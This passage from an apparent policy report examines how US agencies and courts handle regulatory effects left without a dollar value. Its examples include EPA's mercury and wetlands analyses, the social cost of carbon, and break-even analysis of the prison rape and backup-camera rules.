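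Farber, in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation*, says it seems arbitrary to respond to uncertainty by removing benefits from the analysis. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that EPA has biased its analysis by continuing to catalogue costs. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, disagrees, saying that EPA must consider both costs and benefits but that courts have not told it how (remarks to NPR, republished by his law firm, Bracewell, 2026). The Supreme Court left EPA some freedom in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which required it to consider cost before regulating power plants' mercury emissions but did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis.

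According to Greenberg Traurig's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits*, health and environmental groups and a coalition of states filed two challenges in March 2026 to EPA's repeal of limits on toxic emissions from power plants. The law firm expects a court may ask why EPA left health benefits unquantified if it had established tools for estimating them. The fuel economy ruling helps the challengers, and EPA will struggle to argue that it can't measure an effect it has measured for years. But if EPA describes the health effects in words and explains why it distrusts its old figures, it will have done more than NHTSA did.

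### Which omissions judges punish

In these cases, courts have cared less about whether the missing number was a cost or a benefit than about whether the agency could have estimated it. The SEC lost over a cost and NHTSA over a benefit, and in both cases outsiders had already supplied figures. The CFTC was allowed to omit figures for a benefit that nobody could measure and a cost that did not exist yet. Judges are also suspicious when an agency counts uncertain effects on only one side. In the Fifth Circuit, even a benefit that is truly hard to measure may not save a rule if its measured costs are much larger than its measured benefits.

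As with Norway's road plan, an unmeasured effect gets the most weight when someone argues for it. Environmental groups did this when they sent NHTSA a carbon value drawn from 28 peer-reviewed studies. Judges rarely hear about rules that agencies drop before issuing them.

The rulings also give agencies a reason to blame missing data when they leave an effect out, as EPA did in nearly all the analyses Sinden read. An agency that says it cannot obtain the data can cite Sentelle's opinion, but one that admits it chose not to look could lose in court, as EPA did over asbestos.

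## Rules whose benefits gained or lost a number

EPA has analyzed some of its rules more than once, and a benefit has sometimes gained or lost its dollar value between analyses while the harm behind it stayed the same. These cases come closest to testing whether a missing number affects what officials do. The test is rough because the number has usually changed soon after a new president took office, and the new officials wanted different rules anyway. The order of events helps separate the effect of the number from the effect of the change in administration. If officials had already committed to a repeal when the number disappeared, its disappearance did not cause the repeal, though it may have made the repeal easier to defend.

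### Mercury from power plants

Burning coal releases traces of mercury that eventually reach lakes and oceans, where the mercury builds up in fish. When a pregnant woman eats the fish, the mercury can damage her child's developing brain. In 2012 EPA issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, the first federal limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants that burn coal or oil.

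In its 2011 analysis, EPA put the cost of the rule at $9.6 billion a year. It priced only one effect of mercury, the lower IQ (and so lower lifetime earnings) of children whose mothers ate recreationally caught freshwater fish. The rule would save 510 IQ points in this group, worth $4 million to $6 million a year, or roughly $10,000 a point. EPA described the other effects only in words, including damage to the heart and immune system, harm to wildlife, and the effects of mercury in store-bought fish. In the results table, it wrote "+ B" after the benefits, with B standing for everything it had not measured.

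The total was still positive because the equipment that captures toxic pollutants also reduces sulfur dioxide and fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. EPA expected the cleaner air to prevent 4,200 to 11,000 early deaths a year and valued the rule's benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion. Nearly all of that value came from co-benefits, meaning benefits other than the one the rule was written to achieve.

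The Clean Air Act told EPA to regulate these plants only if doing so was "appropriate and necessary." EPA made that finding without considering cost, which it considered only when it set the limits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that EPA should have considered cost first. Justice Scalia wrote that it would not be rational to "impose billions of dollars in economic costs in return for a few dollars" in benefits. Masur and Posner put the ratio of costs to mercury benefits at 1,920 to 1 and think it significantly influenced the Court. They call EPA's failure to put a dollar value on mercury's other harms "fatal to the regulation."

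The tiny figure for mercury benefits made the rule look absurd, but EPA lost in the Supreme Court because it had treated cost as irrelevant. It would have made the same legal error if it had valued those benefits at $20 billion. The Court left open how EPA should weigh costs against benefits and whether co-benefits count, according to the National Law Review. A timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program shows that the D.C. Circuit sent the rule back to EPA in December 2015 without canceling it, and that EPA found in April 2016 that the benefits justified the cost.

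### Pricing mercury's other harms

Researchers have since estimated dollar values for some of the benefits that EPA had only described in words. Giang and Selin (2016), in *Benefits of mercury controls for the United States*, linked a model of how mercury travels through the atmosphere to a model of the economy. They traced mercury into the fish Americans eat, including fish from the global market, and counted heart attacks as well as lost IQ. They estimated that the US rule would bring $147 billion in lifetime benefits to people affected by 2050, according to MIT News' *Global reductions in mercury emissions should lead to billions in economic benefits*. Measured as gains to the whole economy, the estimated benefits were $43 billion.

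Those sums cover decades and, spread evenly over about 35 years, come to roughly $4 billion and $1.2 billion a year. That is hundreds of times EPA's figure but still less than $9.6 billion. The sums also depend heavily on assumptions. Giang and Selin modeled a global mercury treaty in the same way and got a central estimate of $339 billion, but other assumptions gave results from $1.4 billion to $575 billion.

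Mercury emissions from coal plants fell by 90 percent between 2008 and 2020. In *A Template for a State-of-the-Science Assessment of the Public Health Benefits*, Sunderland, Thackray and colleagues (2022) estimated that this decline prevented 146 early deaths a year from heart and circulatory disease, worth $1.2 billion, and produced IQ gains worth $25 million. On these figures, about 98 percent of the priced benefit came from an effect that EPA had mentioned in 2011 but not priced. The rule accounts for only part of the decline, because cheap natural gas was also replacing coal.

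The cost forecast was wrong too. EPA's *Compliance Cost, HAP Benefits, and Ancillary Co-Pollutant Benefits* (2020) cites a consultant's estimate that complying initially cost about $2 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the forecast. The power industry's trade group put the total at more than $18 billion over several years. If the $2 billion cost and the $1.2 billion in mercury benefits are both about right, the rule cost less than twice its mercury benefits, though it had seemed to cost nearly 2,000 times as much. Those benefits alone might still not have justified the rule, but the decision would have been close, and the unpriced harm to wildlife and to children's memory and behavior could have settled it.

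### The reversals of 2020, 2023 and 2026

In May 2020, under President Trump, EPA withdrew its finding that the mercury rule was appropriate and necessary. It kept the 2011 figures but moved the co-benefits to a separate line, and compared $9.6 billion in costs with $4 million to $6 million in mercury benefits "+ B." The unmeasured benefits would have had to be worth nearly $9.6 billion a year to close that gap. EPA acknowledged the lower estimates of actual costs but argued they were still in the billions, far above the priced mercury benefits. It also reviewed the evidence on heart disease and found no further effect it could quantify.

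Two years later, under President Biden, EPA estimated the effect at up to $1.1 billion a year. New research on mercury and heart disease had appeared in the meantime, so politics may not explain the whole change. Still, an agency that calls an effect impossible to quantify may quickly find a way to quantify it once it wants the number.

The co-benefits were valued at $33 billion a year or more, but EPA set that figure aside. It reasoned that this part of the Clean Air Act deals with toxic pollutants, so the benefits of reducing those pollutants should decide whether to regulate them. Otherwise, it argued, it could justify a mercury rule that did almost nothing to reduce mercury. The obvious objection is that avoiding a fatal heart attack benefits a person just as much whichever section of the statute prevented it. EPA accepted in the same memo that Circular A-4 requires an analysis to include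 all benefits. Critics usually propose quantifying benefits that have been left out, but here the largest figure in the analysis had no effect on the finding.

The reversal did not change the pollution limits. Power companies had already installed the equipment and had asked EPA to keep the limits. A coal company sued to strike them down, but the court put its case on hold. EPA restored the finding in its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2023), saying that the 2020 decision had "improperly ignored or undervalued vital health benefits," as quoted by the American Public Power Association. EPA preferred to weigh all the circumstances together, including harms without a dollar estimate. Nobody challenged the restored finding in court.

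In 2024 EPA further tightened the limits on toxic metals, and on mercury from plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. It expected the new limits to cost about $860 million over ten years and valued the health and climate benefits at about half that. The health benefits were $33 million a year, according to Earthjustice's *EPA Dismantles Protections for Mercury and Air Toxics From Power Plants*. EPA adopted the limits even though the costs exceeded the benefits it could price, relying partly on benefits it could not.

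EPA repealed the 2024 limits in February 2026 and restored the 2012 limits. EPA (2026) announced $670 million in savings. In the accompanying analysis, it listed heart attacks, strokes, asthma and lung cancer but "did not quantify or monetize" any of them, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. EPA mainly argued that the 2024 limits cost too much for what they achieved and that the data on lignite plants were thin, according to JD Supra's *EPA Rolls Back Power Plant Air Toxics Updates*.

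Omitting the health figure probably did not change the outcome. The total had been negative even with the figure included, so restoring it would not have made the repeal show a net loss. President Trump had also exempted 68 generating units from the 2024 limits in April 2025, ten months before EPA finished the repeal. The omission did simplify the case for repeal, because EPA could announce the savings without subtracting anything for illness.

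### Wetlands that lost their value

The strongest evidence that officials removed a number to suit a decision comes from wetlands rules. The Clean Water Act protects "waters of the United States," and courts and agencies have argued for decades over which streams and marshes that phrase covers. In 2015 EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers issued a rule that covered more of them. The agencies estimated benefits of $339 million to $572 million a year and costs of $158 million to $465 million. Most of the benefits came from preserving wetlands, which the agencies valued using surveys of what people said they would pay.

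In June 2017 the same two agencies published an analysis for repealing the rule. The estimated costs barely changed, at $162 million to $476 million, but the estimated benefits fell by 85 to 90 percent, to between $34 million and $73 million. The agencies had reclassified the wetland benefits as unquantifiable, which made the rule's costs appear far greater than its benefits.

If the low cost estimate is paired with the low benefit estimate, and the high with the high, the quantified costs exceeded the remaining quantified benefits by about $130 million to $400 million a year. Repeal would therefore be worthwhile only if the wetlands were worth less than that. Two years earlier, the agencies had estimated their value at roughly $300 million to $500 million. Because the agencies now called the value unquantifiable, they did not have to claim that the wetlands were worth less than they had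 estimated.

The agencies explained that the wetland surveys dated from 2000 or earlier and that public attitudes to nature might have changed since. That is a fair reason to doubt the old figures, but attitudes could have changed in either direction. The agencies also applied this reasoning unevenly, since they took their estimates of permit costs from a study published in 2002. The economists Kevin Boyle, Matthew Kotchen and Kerry Smith compared the two analyses in *Science* in 2017 and found no defensible or consistent basis for leaving out the largest category of benefits.

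In February 2017, about four months before the new analysis appeared, President Trump ordered the agencies to review the rule with a view to rescinding or revising it. The agencies dropped the number for wetland benefits after that decision, and the omission served to defend it. Elizabeth Southerland, a senior official in EPA's water office who had just retired, told *The New York Times* that her economists were instructed verbally on 13 June to change the wetland benefits and "did what they were told" three days later. She was a critic of the administration, but her dates fit the published record.

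Even so, the episode suggests that officials think such numbers matter, since they rushed out a new total. When the administration replaced the 2015 rule with a narrower one in 2020, it instead assumed that many states would protect the waters that the federal government no longer did, which also made the reported loss smaller.

### Fine particles and ozone

Until January 2026, the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone were the main reason federal regulation as a whole appeared to be worth its cost. That month, EPA stopped assigning a dollar value to those benefits in its rule on combustion turbines, the gas-burning engines that power plants use to generate electricity. The rule limits nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants.

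EPA's argument in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) is partly about how analysts estimate benefits. They often multiply the tons of pollution a rule prevents by an average benefit per ton. A national average can be badly wrong for a particular rule, because a ton released upwind of Chicago does more harm than one released in an empty desert. EPA also argued that the effects have become harder to estimate as the air has gotten cleaner, because fewer people now breathe the concentrations that researchers originally studied.

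Both problems are real, and EPA had known about them for years. In the 2011 mercury analysis, it warned that its average benefit per ton might over- or understate the true figure. It also calculated the share of the benefit that came from places at least as polluted as the cleanest ones in each of the two studies it relied on, which was 73 percent for one study but only 11 percent for the other. EPA then reported the weakness alongside a wide range. In 2026 it complained that past analysts had given single figures "instead of just ranges," but it gave no range itself.

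Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* also disputes EPA's account of the science. It says expert panels have repeatedly found that fine particles cause early deaths and that the evidence does not support a safe threshold. Some recent studies suggest that each extra microgram does more harm in clean air than in dirty air. If so, excluding the benefits below the official air quality standard, as EPA says it may do, would make the estimates worse.

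The strongest objection is that EPA did not apply the same standard to costs as to health benefits. Resources for the Future complains that the section on uncertainty in the cost estimates is six lines long. That is slightly unfair, because EPA discusses gaps in the cost data elsewhere in the document. But when EPA had no data on what advanced combustion controls cost for smaller turbines, it used the cost of a different technology and noted that the result was probably too high. It accepted that estimate despite the likely error, but would not publish any figure for health benefits until it was "confident enough in the modeling."

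#### What the turbine rule would have looked like with a price

For the final turbine rule, the missing benefit may be small. EPA expected the rule to cost the operators of some turbines $19.4 million over eight years and save the operators of others $53.2 million to $106.4 million, mainly in fuel, for a net saving of $33.8 million to $87.0 million. It reported nitrogen oxides in tons. Its yearly figures add up to anything from 765 tons less pollution over the period than under the old standards to 220 tons more, so it is unclear whether the rule makes the air cleaner or dirtier.

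The more important comparison is with EPA's proposal under President Biden, which would have required advanced pollution controls on many more turbines. EPA valued the proposal's health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024). Utility Dive reports that EPA expected the proposal to cost $166 million and have net benefits of up to $340 million. Those benefits do not carry over to the final rule because it reduces pollution by much less, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law notes in *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*.

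On the most favorable estimates for each, the proposal was worth $340 million and the final rule $87 million. But EPA compared the final rule only with keeping the old standards, so the comparison shows a saving and omits the larger gain that EPA gave up. If EPA had put a dollar value on the health benefits, it would have had to explain why it rejected the option that looked better. It might have had an answer, since the law requires it to base standards on what technology can achieve at reasonable cost, rather than on which option has the highest net benefits. Nothing on record shows that leaving out the dollar value changed EPA's choice, but it made the choice much easier to present.

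An EPA spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that "Not monetizing does not equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact." That is correct in principle, and EPA did describe the illnesses at some length, but it dropped the number of deaths and illnesses as well as their dollar value. Officials are left with only tons of nitrogen oxides to weigh against the cost, and few people know what 300 tons are worth.

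EPA has also used dollar estimates of health benefits to promote decisions that those estimates did not determine. The Clean Air Act bars EPA from considering cost when it sets national limits for fine particles. Yet when EPA tightened those limits in 2024, the first paragraph of its press release cited up to $46 billion in net health benefits and up to $77 in benefits for every dollar spent. In 2026, leaving out such estimates helped EPA promote a weaker rule.

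Opponents are contesting the new practice. The Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups have asked EPA to reconsider and strengthen the turbine rule. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that 21 states and local governments are challenging the mercury repeal, arguing that EPA gave no reasoned basis for it. In April 2026, public interest organizations asked EPA to reconsider the repeal, partly because the agency had failed to quantify the health benefits. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, they then asked the D.C. Circuit to pause their lawsuit for six months while EPA considered the request, but EPA and industry groups opposed the pause.

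### The price of carbon

Carbon dioxide emissions had no official dollar value until after the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2008 that regulators could not leave them out of a fuel economy rule. In 2010 a group of federal agencies published a common figure for the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the damage done by emitting one more ton. To estimate it, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, adding some extra carbon dioxide the second time. They convert the extra warming into damage for each future year, discount the damage to today's money, and divide the total by the number of extra tons.

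The step from warming to damage is the weakest. In *Revisiting the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus, who built one of the three models behind the early official figures, assumed that T degrees Celsius of warming costs the world about 0.236 × T² percent of its income. Under this formula, 3 degrees costs 2.1 percent and 6 degrees costs 8.5 percent. He based the curve on studies of effects that economists had measured, such as lost crops and flooded coasts. Peter Howard's *Omitted Damages* (2014) lists many effects that the models left out or covered poorly, including ocean acidification, wildfires, violent conflict and climate tipping points.

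Nordhaus added 25 percent to the damage he could measure to account for the missing effects, rather than counting them as zero. This allowance makes up about 0.4 percentage points of the 2.1 percent loss at 3 degrees. The 25 percent is a judgment and could be far too low, but readers can see it and replace it. For instance, if the missing effects were as large as the measured ones, the loss would be 3.4 percent.

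Robert Pindyck, an economist who favors taxing carbon, thinks this kind of exercise gives a false impression of knowledge. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called the models "close to useless" for policy because their makers choose the damage curve almost arbitrarily and because the models provide no information about the chance of a climate catastrophe, which may matter most. EPA made a similar complaint about false precision in 2026, but Pindyck concluded that economists should estimate the catastrophic risk more directly, even if crudely, rather than drop the figure.

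The official value of cutting carbon dioxide has changed a great deal. In its 2011 mercury analysis, EPA expected the rule to cut carbon dioxide by about 15 million metric tons a year. The table gives the value of a cut that size under each official figure, without adjusting for inflation.

| Year | Official value per ton | Value of cutting 15 million tons |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | $315 million |
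| 2017 | $1 to $7 | $15 million to $105 million |
| 2021 | $51 | $765 million |
| 2023 (EPA only) | $190 | $2.85 billion |
| 2025 | None for general use | Not counted |

The 2017 drop came mostly from counting only damage inside the United States and giving less weight to the future. The 2023 rise came mostly from newer damage studies and giving the future more weight. Neither change depended on a discovery that carbon dioxide was 30 times more or less harmful than previously thought. EPA still left out many effects in 2023 and said that its $190 estimate was probably too low.

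In *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?* (2015), Robert Hahn, who compiled one of the regulatory scorecards, and Robert Ritz examined major federal rules since 2008 to test whether the official value affected decisions. They found that including it rarely changed whether the agency's preferred option beat doing nothing. One likely reason is that many of the rules saved so much fuel or electricity that their benefits exceeded their costs without it. The study could not detect rules that agencies never proposed, and it provides less evidence about how strict a rule should be, where a few cents a gallon can matter. Still, its findings are a reason not to assume that a new number will change policy.

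On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the group that set the official social cost of greenhouse gases and withdrew its estimates. He also told EPA to consider eliminating the calculation. In May, citing the uncertainty of the estimates, the White House instructed agencies not to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless the law plainly required it, and to count only domestic effects if it did. The estimates are very uncertain, but leaving emissions out of the total treats their cost as zero, which is outside nearly every published range.

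The largest climate repeals followed in 2026. In February, EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In September, it repealed most of the carbon limits on power plants. EPA claimed savings of more than $1.3 trillion from the vehicle repeal and about $310 billion from the power plant repeal (Jones 2026, *EPA Emissions Repeal*). Environmental and public health groups sued over the power plant repeal within days (Gopal 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*).

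Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the extra air pollution from repealing the standards for power plants and light-duty vehicles will cause about $780 billion in harm, in addition to climate damage. That is nearly half the savings EPA claims, although the two figures do not cover exactly the same rules and may not cover the same years.

EPA justifies the vehicle repeal by arguing that Congress never gave it the power to set these standards. If the courts agree, the standards would have to be repealed even if the official value of a ton of carbon were still $190. Otherwise, EPA will need another reason for the repeal and will find it much harder to leave out the value of the climate damage.

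## Ways to decide when an important effect has no number

An agency that leaves a benefit without a dollar value, as EPA now does with reductions in fine particles, still has to decide whether the rule is worth its cost. Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis for such cases, and Sunstein wants agencies to use it much more than they do. Critics doubt that break-even analysis is much better than a hunch, and Masur and Posner would rather agencies state the hunch as a numerical estimate.

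### The break-even calculation

The analyst subtracts monetized benefits from monetized costs. The difference is what the unpriced effect must be worth for the rule to break even. In the earlier example, the rule's effect on the river had to be worth $60 million a year.

A gap in dollars is hard to judge, so the analyst next restates it in units of the effect. If each unit is worth v dollars, the rule breaks even when it delivers N units a year:

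N = (C − M) ÷ v

An agency that knows the number of units but not their value can instead solve for the break-even value per unit, v = (C − M) ÷ N. Someone then has to judge whether the rule could plausibly deliver that many units, or whether one unit could plausibly be worth that much.

#### Rape in prisons

The US government used the first version for the prison rape standards, whose effect it had declined to predict. The standards cover matters such as staffing, training and audits. According to the Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012), more than 209,400 people suffered sexual abuse in custody in 2008.

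The department valued the harm in two ways. Studies of what the public would pay to prevent rape gave about $310,000 for an adult victim of the most serious abuse. Adding the cost of medical care to compensation for suffering, which was based mostly on jury verdicts, gave about $480,000. The department preferred the second method and used lower values for less serious abuse.

In jails, the yearly harm to 109,200 victims came to $26.0 billion. The standards would cost jails $163.4 million a year, so they would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 0.63 percent, or 686 people. The table gives the results for each type of facility, assuming full compliance.

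| Facilities | Yearly cost | Victims in 2008 | Fewer victims needed to break even | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | $64.9 million | 89,700 | 282 | 0.3% |
| Jails | $163.4 million | 109,200 | 686 | 0.6% |
| Juvenile facilities | $131.9 million | 10,600 | 266 | 2.5% |
| Police lockups | $95.5 million | Unknown | 385 | Unknown |
| Community facilities | $12.8 million | Unknown | 52 | Unknown |
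| Total | $468.5 million | | 1,671 | |

The total is less than 1 percent of the known victims, and the department thought the standards could easily achieve that. Other ways of counting victims and valuing the harm raised the total to as much as 2,329. But juvenile facilities would need a reduction about eight times as large as prisons would. For lockups and community facilities, which account for nearly a quarter of the cost, the department could not judge whether the target was modest, because nobody knew how many victims there were.

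The department also had little evidence that the standards would work. A state juvenile justice agency pointed out that no data existed to predict their effect. The department replied that this might be true, but that nobody had cited data showing that such a small reduction was implausible. Sunstein broadly approves of the analysis, but thinks the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least 1,671 cases.

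#### Cameras at the back of cars

In 2014 the Department of Transportation required new cars and light trucks to give drivers a view of the area just behind the vehicle, which in practice meant a camera. It expected this to cost $546 million to $620 million a year. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the benefits given a dollar value came to $265 million to $396 million. The expected costs therefore exceed these benefits by $150 million to $355 million, depending on which estimates are compared.

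The department defended the rule by listing considerations it had not priced: many victims are very young children, the driver is sometimes the child's own parent, and a camera makes parking easier. The department did not carry out a break-even analysis, so Sunstein sketched one, taking the gap between costs and quantified benefits to be about $200 million. If easier driving is worth $30 per car, the benefit is $180 million across the roughly 6 million cars that would otherwise lack a camera. Some research suggests that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, twice the department's usual figure. Using that value adds $45 million, which brings the total to $225 million, enough to close the gap.

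The result depends mostly on the $30, which Sunstein offers as a reasonable lower bound without citing a study. With the higher value for children included, the convenience would have to be worth $17.50 per car if the gap is $150 million and about $52 if it is $355 million, so the rule looks good at the low end of the department's range and doubtful at the high end. Sunstein notes that a camera would cost about $45 for many cars and that many buyers seemed unwilling to pay for one, although they might value it more after using it.

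Even so, the calculation is more useful than the list. A reader who values the convenience at only $10 per car can see that the other unpriced benefits, including sparing parents anguish, would have to be worth at least another $45 million a year.

#### Terrorist attacks

For counter-terrorism rules, the unknown is usually a probability. If an attack would cost L dollars and a rule costs C dollars a year, the rule breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by C ÷ L. This is the same as preventing one attack every L ÷ C years.

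In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed controls on the sale of ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer used in the bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. The department, whose figures Sunstein includes in an appendix, valued the 168 deaths at $6 million each and added the building and other direct losses, for a total of $1.35 billion. The controls would cost $95.5 million a year, so to break even they would have to prevent one such attack every 14.1 years, or cut the yearly chance of one by about 7 percentage points.

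That target is demanding because nobody had carried out another ammonium nitrate attack of that size in the US in the 16 years since Oklahoma City. If such attacks happen once every 16 years, controls that stopped all of them would cost slightly more than they saved. The target also depends on the value given to a life. At $10 million per life, the attack would cost about $2 billion, and the controls would have to prevent one every 21 years to break even.

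The Coast Guard's 2013 proposal for identity card readers at ports had a much easier break-even target. The readers would cost $26.5 million a year and the average attack about $3.5 billion, so the readers would have to prevent one attack every 130.9 years to justify their cost. But an official can't tell whether they could do even that without some idea of how often terrorists would attack ports if there were no readers.

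### Sunstein's case for the method

Sunstein argues that officials can often answer the break-even question without knowing an effect's exact size. If a rule costs $200 million, the agency can go ahead when the lowest believable value of its benefits is above $200 million, and should not when the highest believable value is below it. Officials who cannot agree on a best estimate may still agree on one of these bounds.

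When the data provide no bounds, Sunstein would compare the effect with others that already have a dollar value. A nonfatal injury should be worth less than the $9 million that agencies then used for a life. EPA valued a nonfatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000 and an emergency visit for asthma at $430, which gives officials some idea of how to value another illness.

Counting what a rule improves can help even when the benefit has no dollar value. Sunstein imagines a rule that spends $200 million on cleaner water. If it slightly improves 20 small bodies of water that few people use, it costs $10 million per body of water and is hard to defend. If it greatly improves 200,000, some of them very large, it costs $1,000 each and may well be worth it.

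Even without bounds or comparisons, Sunstein would have the agency state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost. He concedes that the decision may then be little more than a hunch, but readers can dispute the conditions, and the agency can check them later.

Break-even analysis sometimes gives officials very little guidance. One of Sunstein's examples is a financial rule that costs between $300 million and $5 billion, meant to prevent a crisis that would cost between $150 billion and $51 trillion. To break even, the rule might have to cut the chance of a crisis by as much as one in 30 or as little as one in 170,000. In a companion paper, Sunstein suggests that agencies with too little information for break-even analysis use a version of maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while they look for better information. But they would still have to decide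 which disasters to take seriously, including any that the rule itself might cause.

### Where the judgment can go wrong

Sinden objects that without bounds the method rests on intuition and invites political manipulation. In her study, EPA used the method to deal with unmeasured benefits in three rules. Two of them were about cooling water at power plants, and EPA had no data on losses of some affected animals, including sea turtles, shrimp and lobsters.

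The third rule limited air pollution from oil and gas production. EPA calculated that the rule would break even if preventing a ton of volatile organic compounds, which help form smog, was worth $2,900 and reducing the other pollutants was worth nothing. Research in eight urban areas had valued preventing a ton at $280 to $7,000. EPA decided not to use this range, even as a bound, because those areas were too different from the places the rule affected. It still concluded that there was "a reasonable chance" that the benefits would exceed the costs.

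An agency that wants a rule can also call almost any break-even point plausible. A 2011 proposal on loading and unloading tanker trucks would break even if it prevented about 40 percent of certain accidents. The Department of Transportation called 40 percent a reasonable assumption, citing research and expert judgment. It may have been right, but an expected effect that matches the break-even point is suspicious.

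The choice of unit can also affect how large a value seems. The Department of Justice calculated that a rule on accessible toilets would break even if users valued the extra safety, independence and dignity at just under 5 cents a visit for one type of room and about $2.20 for another. Sunstein warns that such small units can mislead, since someone who made two visits a day at $2 each, 300 days a year, would account for $1,200 a year. In Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits*, Farber describes spending $5 million to save a thousand sea otters. That is $5,000 per otter, or 50 cents from each of ten million people, and people may well respond more favorably to the second figure.

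According to Sinden, former EPA official Lisa Heinzerling complains that OIRA often uses the method to relax the cost-benefit test for rules on terrorism and transportation safety but rarely does so for environmental rules.

Bounds and comparisons can also mislead. In *Breaking Bad*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) worries that officials will set an upper bound too low and leave out unlikely disasters. Suppose the river damage in the earlier example is probably worth $20 million a year but has a 5 percent chance of being worth $2 billion. The average is 0.95 × $20 million + 0.05 × $2 billion, or $119 million. An official who asks only whether the damage will probably exceed $60 million will reject a rule that is worth having. Farber notes that officials failed to foresee terrorists using planes as weapons and tsunamis causing nuclear meltdowns.

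Farber also rejects Sunstein's view that a modest improvement in water quality must be worth less than a human life. The dollar value of a life comes from the extra pay that workers accept for small risks, and cleaner water in a large lake could easily be worth more than $9 million to a fishery. Sinden adds that the 20 small bodies of water in Sunstein's example might be breeding grounds for dragonflies that keep mosquitoes away from a nearby town.

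Break-even analysis can also make a decision look like a choice between the proposed rule and nothing. Some groups argued that the Department of Justice's prison standards passed the break-even test so easily that they should be made stricter. The department refused, partly because it feared that states would not fully adopt stricter standards, a reason Farber considers dubious.

Agencies can handle this problem by applying the method to the difference between two versions of a rule. The actual standards cost about $280,000 for each person they had to keep from becoming a victim. At that rate, a stricter version costing $600 million a year would have to protect about 470 more people to justify the extra $131.5 million. The department could then have asked whether the extra measures were likely to do that.

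### Writing down a guess and revising it

Masur and Posner propose a Bayesian approach in which agencies state a rough estimate of the missing effect and revise it as evidence comes in.

Suppose officials think the prison standards are equally likely to reduce the number of victims by 2 percent or to have no effect. The expected reduction is 1 percent, or about 2,090 of the 209,400 victims, which is more than the 1,671 needed to justify the cost. A trial in a few states then gives a result that is three times as likely if the standards do nothing as if they work. The chance that they work falls from one half to one quarter, and the expected reduction falls to about 1,050 victims, so the standards no longer appear worth their cost.

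Unlike a break-even figure, an estimate shows how much the agency expects a rule to achieve, so officials can compare versions of the rule. An official who calls a break-even figure of 1,671 plausible must already have some idea of how well the standards will work, and an estimate makes that idea explicit.

But useful evidence may never become available. If 4 percent of inmates are victims each year, a 2 percent reduction would lower the share to 3.92 percent. A survey of 80,000 inmates would have a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points, nearly twice the change. This also makes it harder for agencies to check their conditions later, as Sunstein hopes they will.

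Critics can fairly say such estimates are falsely precise, as EPA said of its old health figures. An agency can reduce the problem by giving a wide range and explaining where it came from. However, ranges did not eliminate quantification fixation in Chang and colleagues' experiments, so readers may still trust a guess too much. A low guess could do more harm than giving no number, as EPA's tiny figure for mercury arguably did.

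A new administration can also change the estimate without new evidence. Masur and Posner's approach offers some protection if agencies must say what evidence led to each revision. The agencies that dropped the value of wetlands in 2017 would have struggled to point to such evidence. If agencies meet that requirement and publish a range, a rough estimate seems better than none when they have at least some relevant data. When they have no data, a break-even figure is less misleading because it does not imply that they know the size of the effect.

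Better measurement would improve on both. In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, Revesz (2014) welcomes break-even analysis as long as it does not divert attention and money from improving measurement. He credits federal funding with helping researchers quantify important types of benefit.

### Surveys and fuller tables

Agencies can also ask the public what an effect is worth. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a policy, such as preserving a marsh, and ask people whether they would pay a certain amount for it. Such surveys produced the wetland values that the agencies dropped in 2017 and the $310,000 value for preventing a rape.

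Sunstein distrusts these surveys because people tend to offer about the same amount whatever the size of the problem. If ten million people would each pay $5 to save a thousand sea otters, each otter is worth $50,000. If they would also pay $5 to save 100,000 otters, each is worth $500. Critics suspect that people are paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. Defenders reply that careful survey design can limit this problem.

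Farber points out that an official who compares an otter with a human life is in effect answering the same question as survey respondents, but as part of a very small sample, and that special interests can lobby the official more easily. This is a good reason to rely on surveys rather than officials' intuition about prices. But surveys of the public can't supply missing facts, such as how many rapes the prison standards would prevent.

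An easier option is to put unpriced effects in the same table as the total. Circular A-4 already asks agencies to list them in a table, but readers can easily skip a separate one. In its mercury analysis, EPA put "+ B" next to the priced benefits, but this gave no idea of how large the unpriced benefits were. For the river, an agency could instead write "not measured; the rule breaks even if this is worth $60 million a year." In Chang and colleagues' experiment on promoting an employee, the format made little difference when both attributes had numbers, which suggests that adding a break-even figure might help. But a hurried reader may mistake that figure for an estimate of what the river is worth.

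### Do these tools change decisions?

There is little evidence that these methods work. In 2014, Farber called the case for break-even analysis unproven and said a satisfactory answer would require a detailed study of how agencies had used it.

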